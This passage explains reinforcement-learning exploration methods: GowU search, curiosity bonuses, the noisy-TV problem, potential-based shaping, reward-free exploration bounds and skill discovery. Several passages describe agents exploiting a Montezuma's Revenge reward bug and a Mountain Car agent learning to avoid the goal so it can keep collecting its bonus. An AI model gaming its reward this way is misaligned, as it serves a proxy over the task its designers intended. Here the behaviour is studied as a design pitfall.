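Copying the survivors also helps when a mistake doesn't show up immediately. In another example from the same paper, each step along the correct path also offers a wrong turn into a trap, where four out of six moves end the attempt. With 20 such choices, the tree has about six million positions, and an ordinary systematic search may have to visit a large share of them. When a population of particles searches the tree, half of those on the correct path take the wrong turn at each step, but particles in traps die quickly and are replaced by copies of the survivors. The expected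 share on the correct path falls from 1 and levels off at 1/4. With 128 particles, the search will almost certainly reach the end in about 2,700 moves. The example suits this method, and Mhammedi and Cohan point out that any fixed search strategy still needs exponential work on some trees.

The search produces a list of saved states that leads to a high score, but no policy. A second stage trains a policy by working backwards through the list. The agent starts near the end, where a reward is only a few steps away, and learns to collect it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The starting point moves earlier when the agent succeeds in at least 20% of recent attempts, and later when it succeeds in fewer. This continues until the agent succeeds 95% of the time from the beginning. In the 20-step task, an agent that starts at the last step would succeed half the time by chance, and once it had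 learned that step, it could start from the one before.

The second stage, learning to repeat a solution reliably, takes far more frames than finding it the first time. For the Atari games, each search used 400 to 600 million frames, while training the policy took 15 to 20 billion.

### Scores on games and simulated robots

Mhammedi and Cohan tested GowU on three Atari games known to be hard to explore. They compared it with Go-Explore and with RND and the more recent MEME, which both train a policy on novelty rewards. The table shows mean scores.

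| Game | GowU, search only | GowU, final policy | Go-Explore | RND | MEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 98,249 | 196,312 | 43,791 | 8,152 | 9,429 |
| Pitfall! | 54,440 | 101,972 | 6,945 | −3 | 7,821 |
| Venture | 5,012 | 6,436 | 2,281 | 1,859 | 2,583 |

These gaps are large, but the methods were not tested under equal conditions. The other methods' scores come from their own papers, and RND and MEME have to play from the start of the game each time. Go-Explore is the closest comparison, since it also uses saved states.

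Mhammedi and Cohan also tried four simulated robot tasks with sparse rewards, in which the final policy sees only images. In three tasks from a collection called Adroit, a robotic hand with 24 controllable joints must use a hammer, open a door or move a ball to a target. The policies succeeded in 100.0% of attempts with the hammer, 98.1% with the door and 95.2% with the ball. In the fourth task, AntMaze, a four-legged robot must cross a large maze, and it succeeded in 96.1% of attempts. As far as the researchers know, nobody had solved the Adroit tasks from images with sparse rewards and without demonstrations before.

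Lintunen and Machado's Wayfarer, from later in 2026, falls far short of these game scores, averaging 4,187 in Montezuma's Revenge, 1,619 in Venture and −3 in Pitfall!. But it learns from a single copy of the game and cannot return to saved states, a restriction that also applies to most physical robots. Wayfarer instead shortens the search by learning longer behaviours, such as climbing down a ladder, that it can select as one decision. A handful of these can replace the 70 or so decisions needed to reach the first key. Lintunen and Machado do not compare Wayfarer with GowU, and the scores alone don't show which would explore better under the same conditions.

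### What the designers supplied besides the reward

GowU's search used several signals that the designers wrote by hand:

- In the Atari games, losing a life counts as a failure. In Pitfall!, so does losing points, and the designers also switched off the game's 20-minute timer during the search.
- In AntMaze, flipping over counts as a failure, which the program detects from the height and orientation of the robot's body.
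- In the Adroit tasks, a particle earns 1 when the hand first touches the hammer, door handle or ball. If it then loses contact, it counts as having failed.
- In Montezuma's Revenge, a special rule stops the search from exploiting a bug.

The contact reward is simple, but it can make a search much shorter. If the 20-step task had a single checkpoint after step 10, and the agent could restart from it, random play would need about 2,000 attempts instead of a million. The rule about losing contact also assumes that the robot can do the task without letting go of the object, which would be wrong if it had to throw the object or put it down and pick it up again. Mhammedi and Cohan tested individual components only on Montezuma's Revenge, so their tests do not show how well the Adroit search would work without the contact signal.

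They acknowledge that these signals go beyond a purely sparse reward and use information from inside the simulator. The second stage drops the contact reward and trains the policy on the original task reward, so the final policy gets no reward for touching the object. That stage is accurately called sparse, but the search that made it possible relied on the extra signals. When a paper reports success with a sparse reward, it is worth checking what other signals of progress or failure the agent received.

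A bug in Montezuma's Revenge shows that sparse rewards can also be wrong. In one room, if the character jumps from a rope onto a particular platform while carrying a key, it loses the key and gains points. The key in the first room reappears later, so the agent can collect it and repeat the trick forever without finishing the level. Nobody had documented this bug before GowU's search found it. To block it, GowU's designers wrote a program that checks each reward against images of that room and looks for the movement of the jump. If both match, the particle counts as a failure. They also discard any test run with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points, because of a known exploit in the treasure room.

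They did allow another trick, in which some of the highest-scoring policies wait near the first room for the key to reappear instead of travelling to find others. Mhammedi and Cohan consider this a legitimate feature of the game, since some levels require that key more than once. Both tricks raise the score, so the designers had to decide which one counted as cheating.

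## How do curiosity bonuses drive exploration, and when do they mislead?

GowU used novelty to choose which saved state to continue from. An agent that cannot return to saved states has to reach unfamiliar places through its own actions, so most methods add novelty to the reward it learns from:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus.

The weight β sets how much the bonus counts. In the 20-step task, a bonus for unfamiliar positions would reward the agent each time it reached a new furthest step, long before it finished. The main measures of unfamiliarity behave very differently when part of the environment is random.

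### How the bonuses are calculated

The simplest bonus uses visit counts and pays 1/√n or 1/n on the nth visit to a state. It works in a small grid but not with camera images, which hardly ever repeat. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) deals with this through pseudo-counts, which come from a model that estimates how probable each image is, given the images so far. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it once more, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. In an ordinary table of counts these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), where N is the count for that image and n is the total. Solving for N gives

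N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 1.94, as if the agent had seen the image about twice. If it rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is 196. An image the agent has never seen can have a high pseudo-count if it resembles many earlier ones. According to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), pseudo-counts grow roughly in line with real counts under certain assumptions.

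Schmidhuber proposed a different bonus in 1991. The agent trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and earns more when the model is wrong. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write this bonus as

bonus = ‖predicted next state − actual next state‖.

The model makes larger errors in unfamiliar situations. As it learns, the errors shrink, and the agent gains more by going elsewhere.

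With camera images, the error covers every pixel, including those that don't matter. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the agent would stay curious about them indefinitely. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) predicts features of the image instead. One network turns each image into a list of features φ, which it learns by guessing which action the agent took between two consecutive images. The leaves give no clue about the action, so the network has no reason to represent them. A second network predicts the next features, and the bonus is

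bonus = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²,

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η is a scaling factor. With this as its only reward, an agent learned to cross a significant portion of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

Random Network Distillation (RND), which GowU uses to break ties, replaces the prediction of the future with an artificial problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, take a neural network f with random weights and never train it. A second network f̂ learns to reproduce the output of f on the images the agent sees, and the bonus is its error on the current image:

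bonus = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖².

The output of f has no meaning, but f̂ matches it well only on images similar to those it has trained on, so the error indicates how unfamiliar an image is. When Burda and colleagues trained agents in Montezuma's Revenge on this bonus alone, the agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. The measure is imperfect, particularly early on. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) points out that the bonus varies across states at the start of training, even though all of them are equally new.

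Ensemble disagreement uses several models of the environment that start from different random weights. The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

bonus = Var(f₁(s, a), f₂(s, a), …, f_k(s, a)).

Models trained on plenty of similar data should agree, even if the outcomes are random, because each learns the same average outcome. But training and running several models takes extra compute.

Information gain measures learning more directly. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the environment, and the bonus is the amount by which an observation changes it:

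bonus = KL(beliefs after ‖ beliefs before).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between an agent's beliefs before and after an observation measures how much information the agent gained, and it is zero if the beliefs stay the same. If the agent thinks a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, trying the handle gives one bit of information, and trying it again gives none. The divergence is often impractical to calculate for complex models. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* also concludes that an agent given a bonus proportional to its immediate information gain explores too little to guarantee near-optimal learning, even with a small number of states.

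Learning progress, another of Schmidhuber's proposals from 1991, is a cheaper substitute. It rewards the improvement in the model's prediction after a training step:

bonus = error before the update − error after it.

### Noise and ignorance

Suppose an agent can open two boxes. Box A always contains a 1, while a coin toss decides each time whether box B contains a 0 or a 1. An agent that knows nothing predicts 0.5 for both, with a squared error of 0.25. After many openings, its prediction for box A is close to 1 and the error is close to 0. For box B, the best prediction is still 0.5 and the error is still 0.25.

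The error on box A came from ignorance (epistemic uncertainty), which experience removes, while the error on box B comes from noise (aleatoric uncertainty), which remains however often the agent looks. Prediction error doesn't distinguish between the two, so an agent that seeks it will end up opening box B forever. Researchers call this failure the noisy-TV problem, after the standard example of a television showing static.

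Even a small curiosity bonus can keep an agent watching a screen instead of pursuing its task. With a discount factor of 0.99, a screen that yields a bonus of 0.05 at every step is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5. A task reward of 1 that takes 50 steps to reach is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6, so the agent does better by watching the screen unless the task reward is above 8. If the bonus were instead 0.05/√n on the nth viewing, the screen would be worth about 0.8 at first but only about 0.4 after 100 viewings, when the agent would do better to pursue the task.

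The other bonuses work better on box B. All the models in an ensemble come to predict 0.5, so their disagreement disappears. Information gain also goes to zero, because once the agent is sure the coin is fair, another toss gives it no new information. Learning progress should average close to zero. Visit counts and RND work too, since the box has only two possible contents and both soon become familiar, but these two bonuses fail when the noise never repeats, as with a television that shows an endless series of new images.

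ICM can ignore a television that the agent has no influence over. But if the agent can change the channel, the image depends on its actions, and ICM's features may include it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this weakness. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) had already demonstrated it in a maze with a television that switched to a random channel when the agent took a certain action. The television drastically slowed learning, though in long runs the agents sometimes learned to collect the task reward consistently. According to the 2018 study, prediction errors can also persist in an environment that isn't random, if the model is too simple or the agent sees too little of the state.

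### Three recent remedies

Rewarding learning progress is an obvious remedy, but progress is hard to measure. The error on a random image varies from one viewing to the next, so the difference between two errors may be mostly due to chance. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, propose one called learning progress monitoring (LPM). One network predicts the next observation and trains at regular intervals. A second network learns how large an error the previous version of the first would make, on average, for a given observation and action. The bonus is

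bonus = expected log error of the previous version − log error of the current version.

Averaging removes much of the randomness from one side of the comparison. Hou and colleagues prove that the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. The proof assumes, among other things, that the noise is normally distributed.

The test used Mountain Car, a simulation of a car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra control that freezes the car and replaces its readings with random numbers. The table shows what percentage of 100 regions of the state space the agent visited, averaged over five runs. ETD, one of the comparison methods, rewards states that take a long time to reach from earlier ones in the episode.

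| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| ETD | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error on ICM features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

LPM lost the least to noise, but four other methods, including one not shown here, explored more when there was no noise. LPM's lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is small compared with the variation between its runs, which had a standard deviation of 14.6 points. Similarly, in a 3D maze with 2,176 positions, LPM visited the most positions when a wall showed flickering pixels (1,434) or an action triggered random images (1,340), but ETD was slightly ahead without noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

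Curiosity-Critic, by Bhaskara and Wang, estimates the noise and subtracts it:

bonus = current prediction error − error expected to remain after training.

A second network, the critic, estimates the remaining error by learning from the model's error just after each update. For box B, it would learn a value of 0.25, and the bonus would fall to zero. Bhaskara and Wang argue that the critic can learn this value early, because estimating how hard something is to predict is easier than predicting it. In their test, the critic's estimate came within 5% of the true noise level by step 400 of 35,000.

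The test used a 30 × 30 grid in which each cell shows the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell always shows the same pattern. In the right half, the pattern is random on every visit. The aim was to learn the left half, and the table gives the model's average final error there over five runs.

| Exploration method | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
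| RND, given the pixels | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Random movement | 2.35 |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.74 |

Four of the bonuses did worse than moving at random. Training on a random pattern makes the model slightly better at predicting that same pattern, so one-step learning progress can count noise as progress, which helps explain its result. RND succeeded or failed depending on which inputs the designers chose, because positions repeat and random pixels don't. Random movement is a strong baseline here because the grid has no obstacles. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested their method in anything larger.

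Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, build a bonus from contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell true future states from unrelated ones. Their method, C-TeC, rewards the agent when what followed an action seemed unlikely to the model:

bonus = ‖φ(s, a) − ψ(future state)‖.

Here φ is the learned representation of the current state and action, and ψ is that of a state the agent reached later in the same attempt. Static doesn't help distinguish a state the agent later reached from an unrelated one, so training doesn't push the representations to include it. In a 256 × 256 grid with a noisy region, the agent visited every cell, but Mohamed and colleagues don't report results for any other bonus on that grid.

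Without noise, C-TeC explored more widely than RND and ICM with a simulated four-legged robot, a humanoid and a robot arm. With C-TeC, the humanoid learned to leave a U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall, which it did not learn with any other method. C-TeC did better than ETD with the humanoid and much better in Crafter, a survival game, but ETD did better with the arm, and the two were about equal with the four-legged robot.

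### Treating knowledge as part of the state

These remedies try to reward learning rather than noise, but an agent can also learn things that don't help with its task. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) offer a theory of what a bonus should reward. They use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the state combines the physical state s with the history h of all the agent's observations, actions and rewards. Two agents at the same point in a maze are in different states if only one has searched the left half. The best policy for the BAMDP is the best way to explore and learn.

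In one example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. Moving to a nearby bush gives a reward of -5. The bush has a 10% chance of having food worth 150 per step, and otherwise has nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 21/0.05 = 420, while moving to the bush for good is worth 280 on average. But a caterpillar that tries the bush and returns if it is empty can expect about 600. Many standard algorithms choose as if their estimates would never change, so they compare 420 with 280 and stay on the weed. A bonus for trying new places can correct this.

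Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a state into two parts. With h₀ for what the agent knew at the start and V\* for the best expected return,

V\*(s, h) = V\*(s, h₀) + [V\*(s, h) − V\*(s, h₀)].

The first term is the value of opportunity, or what the physical state would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing. It is high near a known goal. The term in brackets is the value of information, the difference that the agent's knowledge makes. Watching static adds to the agent's history but not to the value of information, because it doesn't help the agent get more reward. Searching an empty part of a maze yields no reward, but it adds to the value of information because it narrows the remaining search.

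Counts, prediction error and information gain are rough signals of the value of information, while a reward for approaching a goal signals the value of opportunity. A bonus misleads the agent when it matches these values poorly. Lidayan and colleagues describe a driverless taxi with a penalty for surprise. The penalty is useful near erratic drivers, but if it also covers changing advertisements, the taxi will take needless detours to avoid Times Square.

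Even a badly matched bonus can be made safe in the long run. The 1999 shaping theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell covers potentials that depend on the physical state. Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on the whole history:

F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁).

The first proof covers meta-learning, in which training produces a learning algorithm instead of a single policy. It shows that a bonus of this form never changes which learning algorithm is best, while a bonus of any other form changes it in at least one environment.

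In ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for a good policy in one environment, the guarantee needs further conditions. The potential must have an upper limit and never fall during training. All episodes must also have the same length, or the agent must receive the remaining shaping rewards at once when an episode ends early. Under these conditions, the policy with the highest shaped return eventually comes as close as desired to the best policy for the task.

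The proof uses the same cancellation as before. Over an episode of N steps, the shaping rewards add up to γᴺφ(end) − φ(start), so the agent's behaviour can affect only the potential at the end. If the potential never falls and has an upper limit, it must eventually almost stop rising, after which the agent can gain almost nothing from it.

Another example from the paper has 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward. The potential is the number of different levers tried so far, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent has tried 40 levers, a new one earns 0.9 × 41 − 40 = −3.1 in shaping reward and an old one earns 0.9 × 40 − 40 = −4, so a new lever is better by 0.9. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull earns −10, so the shaping no longer affects its choice. Lidayan and colleagues compared this with an entropy bonus, which rewards variety in the last ten pulls. With that bonus,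 the agent kept switching between the rewarding lever and the others.

The theorem doesn't establish how long the agent will take to reach this point, or that it will find the best policy. It also excludes some natural bonuses. Prediction error can't serve as this kind of potential because it goes up when the agent watches a noisy television and down when it looks away. A count of different images can't either if the television never repeats itself, because the count then has no upper limit.

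Lidayan and colleagues show how to convert ICM's bonus by splitting it into two parts. The first is ordinary potential-based shaping that uses a fixed model's error as a measure of novelty. The second is a potential equal to the best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions. In an environment with eight states, an agent given the original bonus at a high weight learned to watch the television, while one given the converted bonus learned to collect the task reward. A person has to do the conversion, which includes choosing what to hold fixed and when to refresh it.

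### The Mountain Car test

Lidayan and colleagues also tested their theory on Mountain Car, this time with a task reward. The agent loses 1 point per step until the car reaches a flag on the hill or 200 steps have passed. The car's engine is too weak to drive it straight up, so the car must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. They trained agents with PPO, a standard algorithm, and compared three ways to reward distance from the bottom of the valley, using ten runs for each.

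The first bonus increased the reward at each step by four times the car's current distance from the bottom. The car got further up the slopes early in training, but eventually learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus. More than 0.25 units from the bottom, the bonus exceeds the 1-point penalty for each step, so the car would stop gaining reward if it reached the flag and ended the episode. A smaller multiplier might have avoided this, but the designer would have to know how small to make it.

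The second used the current distance as an ordinary potential. This preserved the best policy but didn't help the agent learn, possibly because the car lost its shaping reward each time it rolled back down.

The third used a smoothed version of the greatest distance from the bottom reached so far in training as the potential. This value never falls, and the width of the track limits it. The agent learned to reach the flag sooner than without shaping and did not learn to avoid it. Lidayan and colleagues report that this holds at any multiplier. The method worked well because they knew distance from the bottom mattered in this task. A designer may not know what to measure for a robot with a camera.

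### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that persist

A bonus based on counts or prediction error fades if the environment has a limited number of states, the model can learn to predict them, and the agent's record carries over from one episode to the next. The bonus then mainly affects what the agent tries first, and the task reward eventually determines the agent's behavior.

If any of these conditions fails, the bonus can keep competing with the task reward, as can happen with noise or endless new images. A bonus for states that are new within the current episode resets every episode, so it persists even in a small, predictable environment. C-TeC's bonus doesn't fall to zero in the limit either. Mohamed and colleagues consider this an advantage over RND and ICM, which makes sense when exploration is the only aim. They leave combining the bonus with a task reward to future work, but its persistence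 could be a disadvantage in that setting.

Burda and colleagues divide the RND bonus by a running estimate of how much its returns vary. This keeps the bonus on a consistent scale and makes the method easier to tune, but it can also partly cancel the fading of the bonus. They also let the agent count bonuses it could earn after "game over", so that the risk of dying doesn't deter it from attempting a difficult jump. They don't count task rewards past "game over", because the agent could then collect the same reward near the start repeatedly by dying and starting again.

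An agent trained only on a curiosity bonus may not keep performing a task well once the bonus fades. In the experiment with RND as the only reward, four of five runs under the best settings reached a top score of 6,700 in Montezuma's Revenge, but the scores did not stay high. Once picking up keys and opening doors became familiar, the agent had no reason to keep doing them.

A curiosity bonus is a measurable proxy, chosen by a designer, for knowledge that will help with the task. The designer also decides whether RND receives pixels or positions, a choice that changed the final error in Bhaskara and Wang's grid from 6.84 to 2.22. In one version of their robot experiments, Mohamed and colleagues restricted C-TeC to the position of the robot's body or of the cube it had to move. For the robot at the cabinet, a designer could similarly restrict the bonus to the position of the middle drawer.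 The robot would then explore that drawer, but the bonus would give it as much reason to close the drawer as to open it.

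## Can an agent explore first and be told the task later?

The robot at the cabinet could also explore before anyone chooses a task, and receive its reward function afterwards. Theorists have calculated how much exploration this takes in small environments, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Meta have trained a humanoid robot that accepts new tasks this way.

### Exploring for every possible reward

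In the two-phase method of Jin and colleagues, the agent can no longer act once it receives a reward function. It must use the data it has already collected to compute a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. The same data must be enough for every reward function, including one chosen to expose gaps in the data.

Suppose an environment has S = 100 states, A = 4 actions and episodes of H = 20 steps, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. The return is then at most 20, and the designer wants a policy whose expected return is within ε = 0.2 of the best policy's.

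Some states are so hard to reach that no agent could collect enough data on them. Jin and colleagues call a state significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ, and they set δ = ε/(2SH²), which is 2.5 in a million here. The agent can ignore the rest. It ignores at most 100 × 20 combinations of state and step, reaches each with a probability below δ, and can gain or lose at most 20 points each time it does. Together they can change the return by no more than 0.1.

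The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It learns to reach each state at each step, using a separate artificial reward for each combination. In the example this means 2,000 separate runs. It keeps all the policies that these runs produce.
2. It changes each policy so that it acts at random once it reaches its target, which ensures that the data include every action there.
3. It repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, plays an episode with it and records what happens.
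4. From the recorded episodes, it estimates the probability that each action leads from one state to another.
5. When a reward arrives, it computes a good policy for the estimated environment with a standard planning method.

A policy designed to reach a significant state and take a given action there can do so at most 2SAH times as often as the recorded episodes do, or 16,000 times as often in the example.

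Jin and colleagues prove that with enough episodes, the estimated environment predicts the return of every policy under every reward to within ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the best policy has a real return of 15. Its estimated return is then at least 14.8. The planner may also fall short by up to 0.2, so it finds a policy with an estimated return of at least 14.6 and a real return of at least 14.4. The total loss is at most 3ε, so the designer can choose a smaller ε to get the accuracy they want.

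This also helps with diagnosis. If the guarantee holds and the robot still behaves badly, the fault must be in the reward rather than the search.

### Why an unknown reward needs more data

The main term in the number of episodes is H⁵S²A/ε². Jin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes in the worst case. This lower bound is S times larger than the H²SA/ε² episodes that are enough for a single reward known from the start. In the example, leaving out constants and logarithms, the lower bound for unknown rewards is 400 million episodes, compared with 4 million for the known reward.

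A smaller case shows where the factor comes from. Suppose a button sends the agent to one of 100 rooms, all equally likely, and the designer has already announced that 50 of them give 1 point. The agent only needs to estimate the average reward for pressing the button. After 16 presses, its estimate is off by about 0.1 on average.

Now suppose the designer chooses the rewarded rooms after seeing the data, and picks those that came up more often than expected. The average reward in the data is then too high, by about 0.1 even after 1,600 presses. To estimate the average accurately for any later choice of rooms, the agent has to learn the probabilities of all 100 rooms, which takes 100 times as many presses.

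In the lower-bound proof, Jin and colleagues put many states much like this button near the end of a branching tree, each with its own unknown probabilities. A later reward can make any one of these states the only one worth visiting, so the agent has to learn roughly S probabilities at each of roughly S states. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) takes its analysis of a single such state from this proof.

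The extra data are worth collecting only if the designer will try enough rewards. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the break-even number at roughly the number of states. By that estimate, a designer who expects to revise a reward ten times in an environment with 100 states would do better to let the agent explore again for each revision.

The agent needs much less exploration if the candidate rewards are fixed before it starts, even if it can't see them. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) cites a result for N such rewards in which the extra factor is about log N instead of S, the number of states. For 100 candidates, log N is less than 5. This guarantee doesn't cover a reward that a designer writes after watching the agent, because that reward depends on the data. Trial-and-error design usually works that way, so it needs the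 stronger guarantee, which requires more exploration.

### Adaptive exploration and large environments

The first algorithm runs a separate search for every state and step, however easy the state is to reach. Kaufmann and colleagues direct exploration to wherever the agent's predictions could be most wrong. Without discounting, their algorithm keeps this upper limit on the error for each state s, action a and step h:

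E_h(s, a) = the smaller of H − h and (H − h)√(2β/n) + Σ p̂(s′) max_b E_{h+1}(s′, b).

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state at that step, p̂(s′) is the estimated probability that s′ comes next, and β grows slowly with n. The square root reflects the uncertainty about this action, and the sum adds the uncertainty about what follows. With high probability, the limit holds for every policy and every reward at once. The agent always takes the action with the largest limit and stops exploring when the limit at the starting state falls to ε/2.

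This takes on the order of (SAH⁴/ε²)(log(1/p) + S) episodes, where p is the probability that the guarantee fails. That is a factor of H fewer than the first algorithm needs. With 100 states, lowering p from 1% to one in a million increases the number of episodes by only about 9%.

For a robot with a camera, any bound that grows with the number of states is useless. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, replace the states with d features that describe each state and action. If the probability of every next state and the reward are both weighted sums of these features, the agent needs on the order of d³H⁶/ε² episodes, no matter how many states there are. It explores with a bonus proportional to

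√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

where φ is the list of features for the current state and action, and Λ summarises the features it has met so far. The bonus is large for unfamiliar combinations of features. If every state and action had its own feature, it would be close to 1/√n, the simplest novelty bonus.

In *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Zhang, Zhou and Gu (2021) prove a similar bound for any reward, even one that doesn't fit the features. They assume only that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of d known functions. They also review work on small environments, where one algorithm now matches the lower bound of Jin and colleagues up to logarithmic factors, provided that actions have the same effects at every step of an episode.

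A weaker assumption makes the problem exponentially hard. Wang and colleagues consider features that can express the long-run value of each action under the best policy, but not how the environment works. They describe a tree of corridors in which the agent turns left or right at every step. Near the end, only one combination of corridor and turn leads to a special room, where one of two doors leads to the prize. With H = 32, there are about a billion combinations, and the features don't indicate which is right.

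The agent therefore has to try them one by one. After 43 million episodes, it still has less than a 10% chance of having found the room. Even if the later reward revealed the route to the room, the agent would still have to guess the door. An agent that knew the reward while exploring would need only a polynomial number of episodes, since this environment has no randomness. A reward-free agent would also need only polynomially many if it could query a simulator about any state and action, including ones it had never reached.

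| Setting | Episodes, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| One reward, known in advance | SAH²/ε² |
| Any later reward, lower bound | S²AH²/ε² |
| Any later reward, first algorithm | S²AH⁵/ε² |
| Any later reward, adaptive algorithm | S²AH⁴/ε² |
| Environment and reward linear in d features | d³H⁶/ε² |
| Only the best long-run values linear, lower bound | 2ᴴ |

### Learning skills before there is a task

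Few real tasks come with a list of states or with features that describe the environment exactly. In practice, researchers often have the agent learn varied behaviours first, hoping that one will suit the later task.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues proposed a well-known method of this kind, DIAYN, in *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018). Each episode begins with a random skill number z, which the policy receives as an input. A second network estimates from the current state which skill the agent is using, and the reward is

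log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q is that network's estimate and p is the probability of drawing the skill. With ten equally likely skills, a state that identifies the skill for certain earns log 10, or about 2.3, while a state that gives no clue earns nothing. On average, this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states, which measures how much the state reveals about the skill. DIAYN adds a bonus for varied actions within each skill, so that skills have to differ clearly to remain recognisable.

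The reward doesn't depend on how far apart the states are. A robot arm could earn the maximum reward by holding still in ten slightly different postures, without touching the cabinet.

METRA (2023), by Park, Rybkin and Levine, corrects this by measuring distance in time steps. It learns a map φ that places states in an abstract space, with the restriction that two consecutive states can be at most 1 apart. Each skill z is a direction in that space, and each step earns

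(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz.

Over an episode, the rewards sum to (φ(last state) − φ(first state))ᵀz, because the terms in between cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. The agent can earn a lot only by reaching states that take many steps to reach, so small changes of posture earn little. But the objective doesn't give more reward for useful destinations. For the drawer robot, one skill might open the middle drawer and another might fold the arm behind the cabinet.

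Empowerment applies a similar idea to states instead of skills. It measures how much influence the agent's next n actions have over where it ends up:

empowerment(s) = max I(a₁, …, aₙ ; sₙ | s).

I is again mutual information, and the maximum is over the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions. If the environment is deterministic, the maximum is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. In the middle of an open grid with four moves, the agent can reach four states in one step, which gives 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave the agent where it is, so it can reach three states, which gives 1.58 bits.

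An agent that seeks empowerment has no reason to watch static, because its actions don't change the picture, but it might well pick up the remote control. At the cabinet, holding a handle could count for more than standing back, because the robot could then open or close the drawer. But empowerment, like a novelty bonus, doesn't favour opening the drawer over closing it.

Once the agent is given a task, it has to find the right skill. It can try each skill and keep the best, or train further with the task reward. An agent that uses forward-backward representations instead calculates which policy to use.

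### How a reward becomes a task vector

Touati and Ollivier introduced this approach in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021). It starts from the successor measure, which counts the discounted visits that a policy will make to each state s⁺ after taking action a in state s:

M(s, a, s⁺) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ₊₁ = s⁺).

Apart from a scale factor, this is the discounted occupancy. The expected return is the sum of these visits multiplied by the rewards:

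Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s⁺) r(s⁺).

Suppose a robot moves between a kitchen, a hall and a bathroom, with a discount factor of 0.9. The discounted visits always add up to 10, and under one policy they are 7, 2 and 1. If each visit to the kitchen gives a reward of 1, the policy's value is 7. If the reward is instead 1 for the hall and 3 for the bathroom, its value is 5. The robot needs no new experience to evaluate the second reward, because the discounted visits depend only on the policy and the environment.

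A table of M for every policy would be far too large, so the method approximates it with two neural networks:

M(s, a, s⁺) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀ B(s⁺) w(s⁺).

F, the forward network, produces d numbers that summarise where the agent will go if it takes action a and then follows policy z. B, the backward network, produces d numbers that summarise how to reach s⁺. The weight w(s⁺) is the share of the training data in which s⁺ occurs. Substituting this into the formula for the return gives

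Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀ Σ w(s⁺) B(s⁺) r(s⁺).

Everything the agent needs to know about the reward is now in the sum on the right, a list of d numbers called the task vector:

z_r = average of r(s)B(s) over states from the training data.

The method also uses task vectors to index policies. Policy z always takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. If the agent sets z to z_r, it takes the action with the highest estimated return under r. Touati and Ollivier prove that if the approximation is exact for every z, policy z_r is optimal for any reward r.

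For example, suppose B gives each state a vector of two numbers, and four equally common states have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A reward of 1 in the first state gives the task vector (0.25, 0), and a reward of 1 in the second gives (0, 0.25). Rewarding both gives (0.25, 0.25), so adding two rewards adds their vectors. To make the agent reach a single goal state g, the user can set z = B(g).

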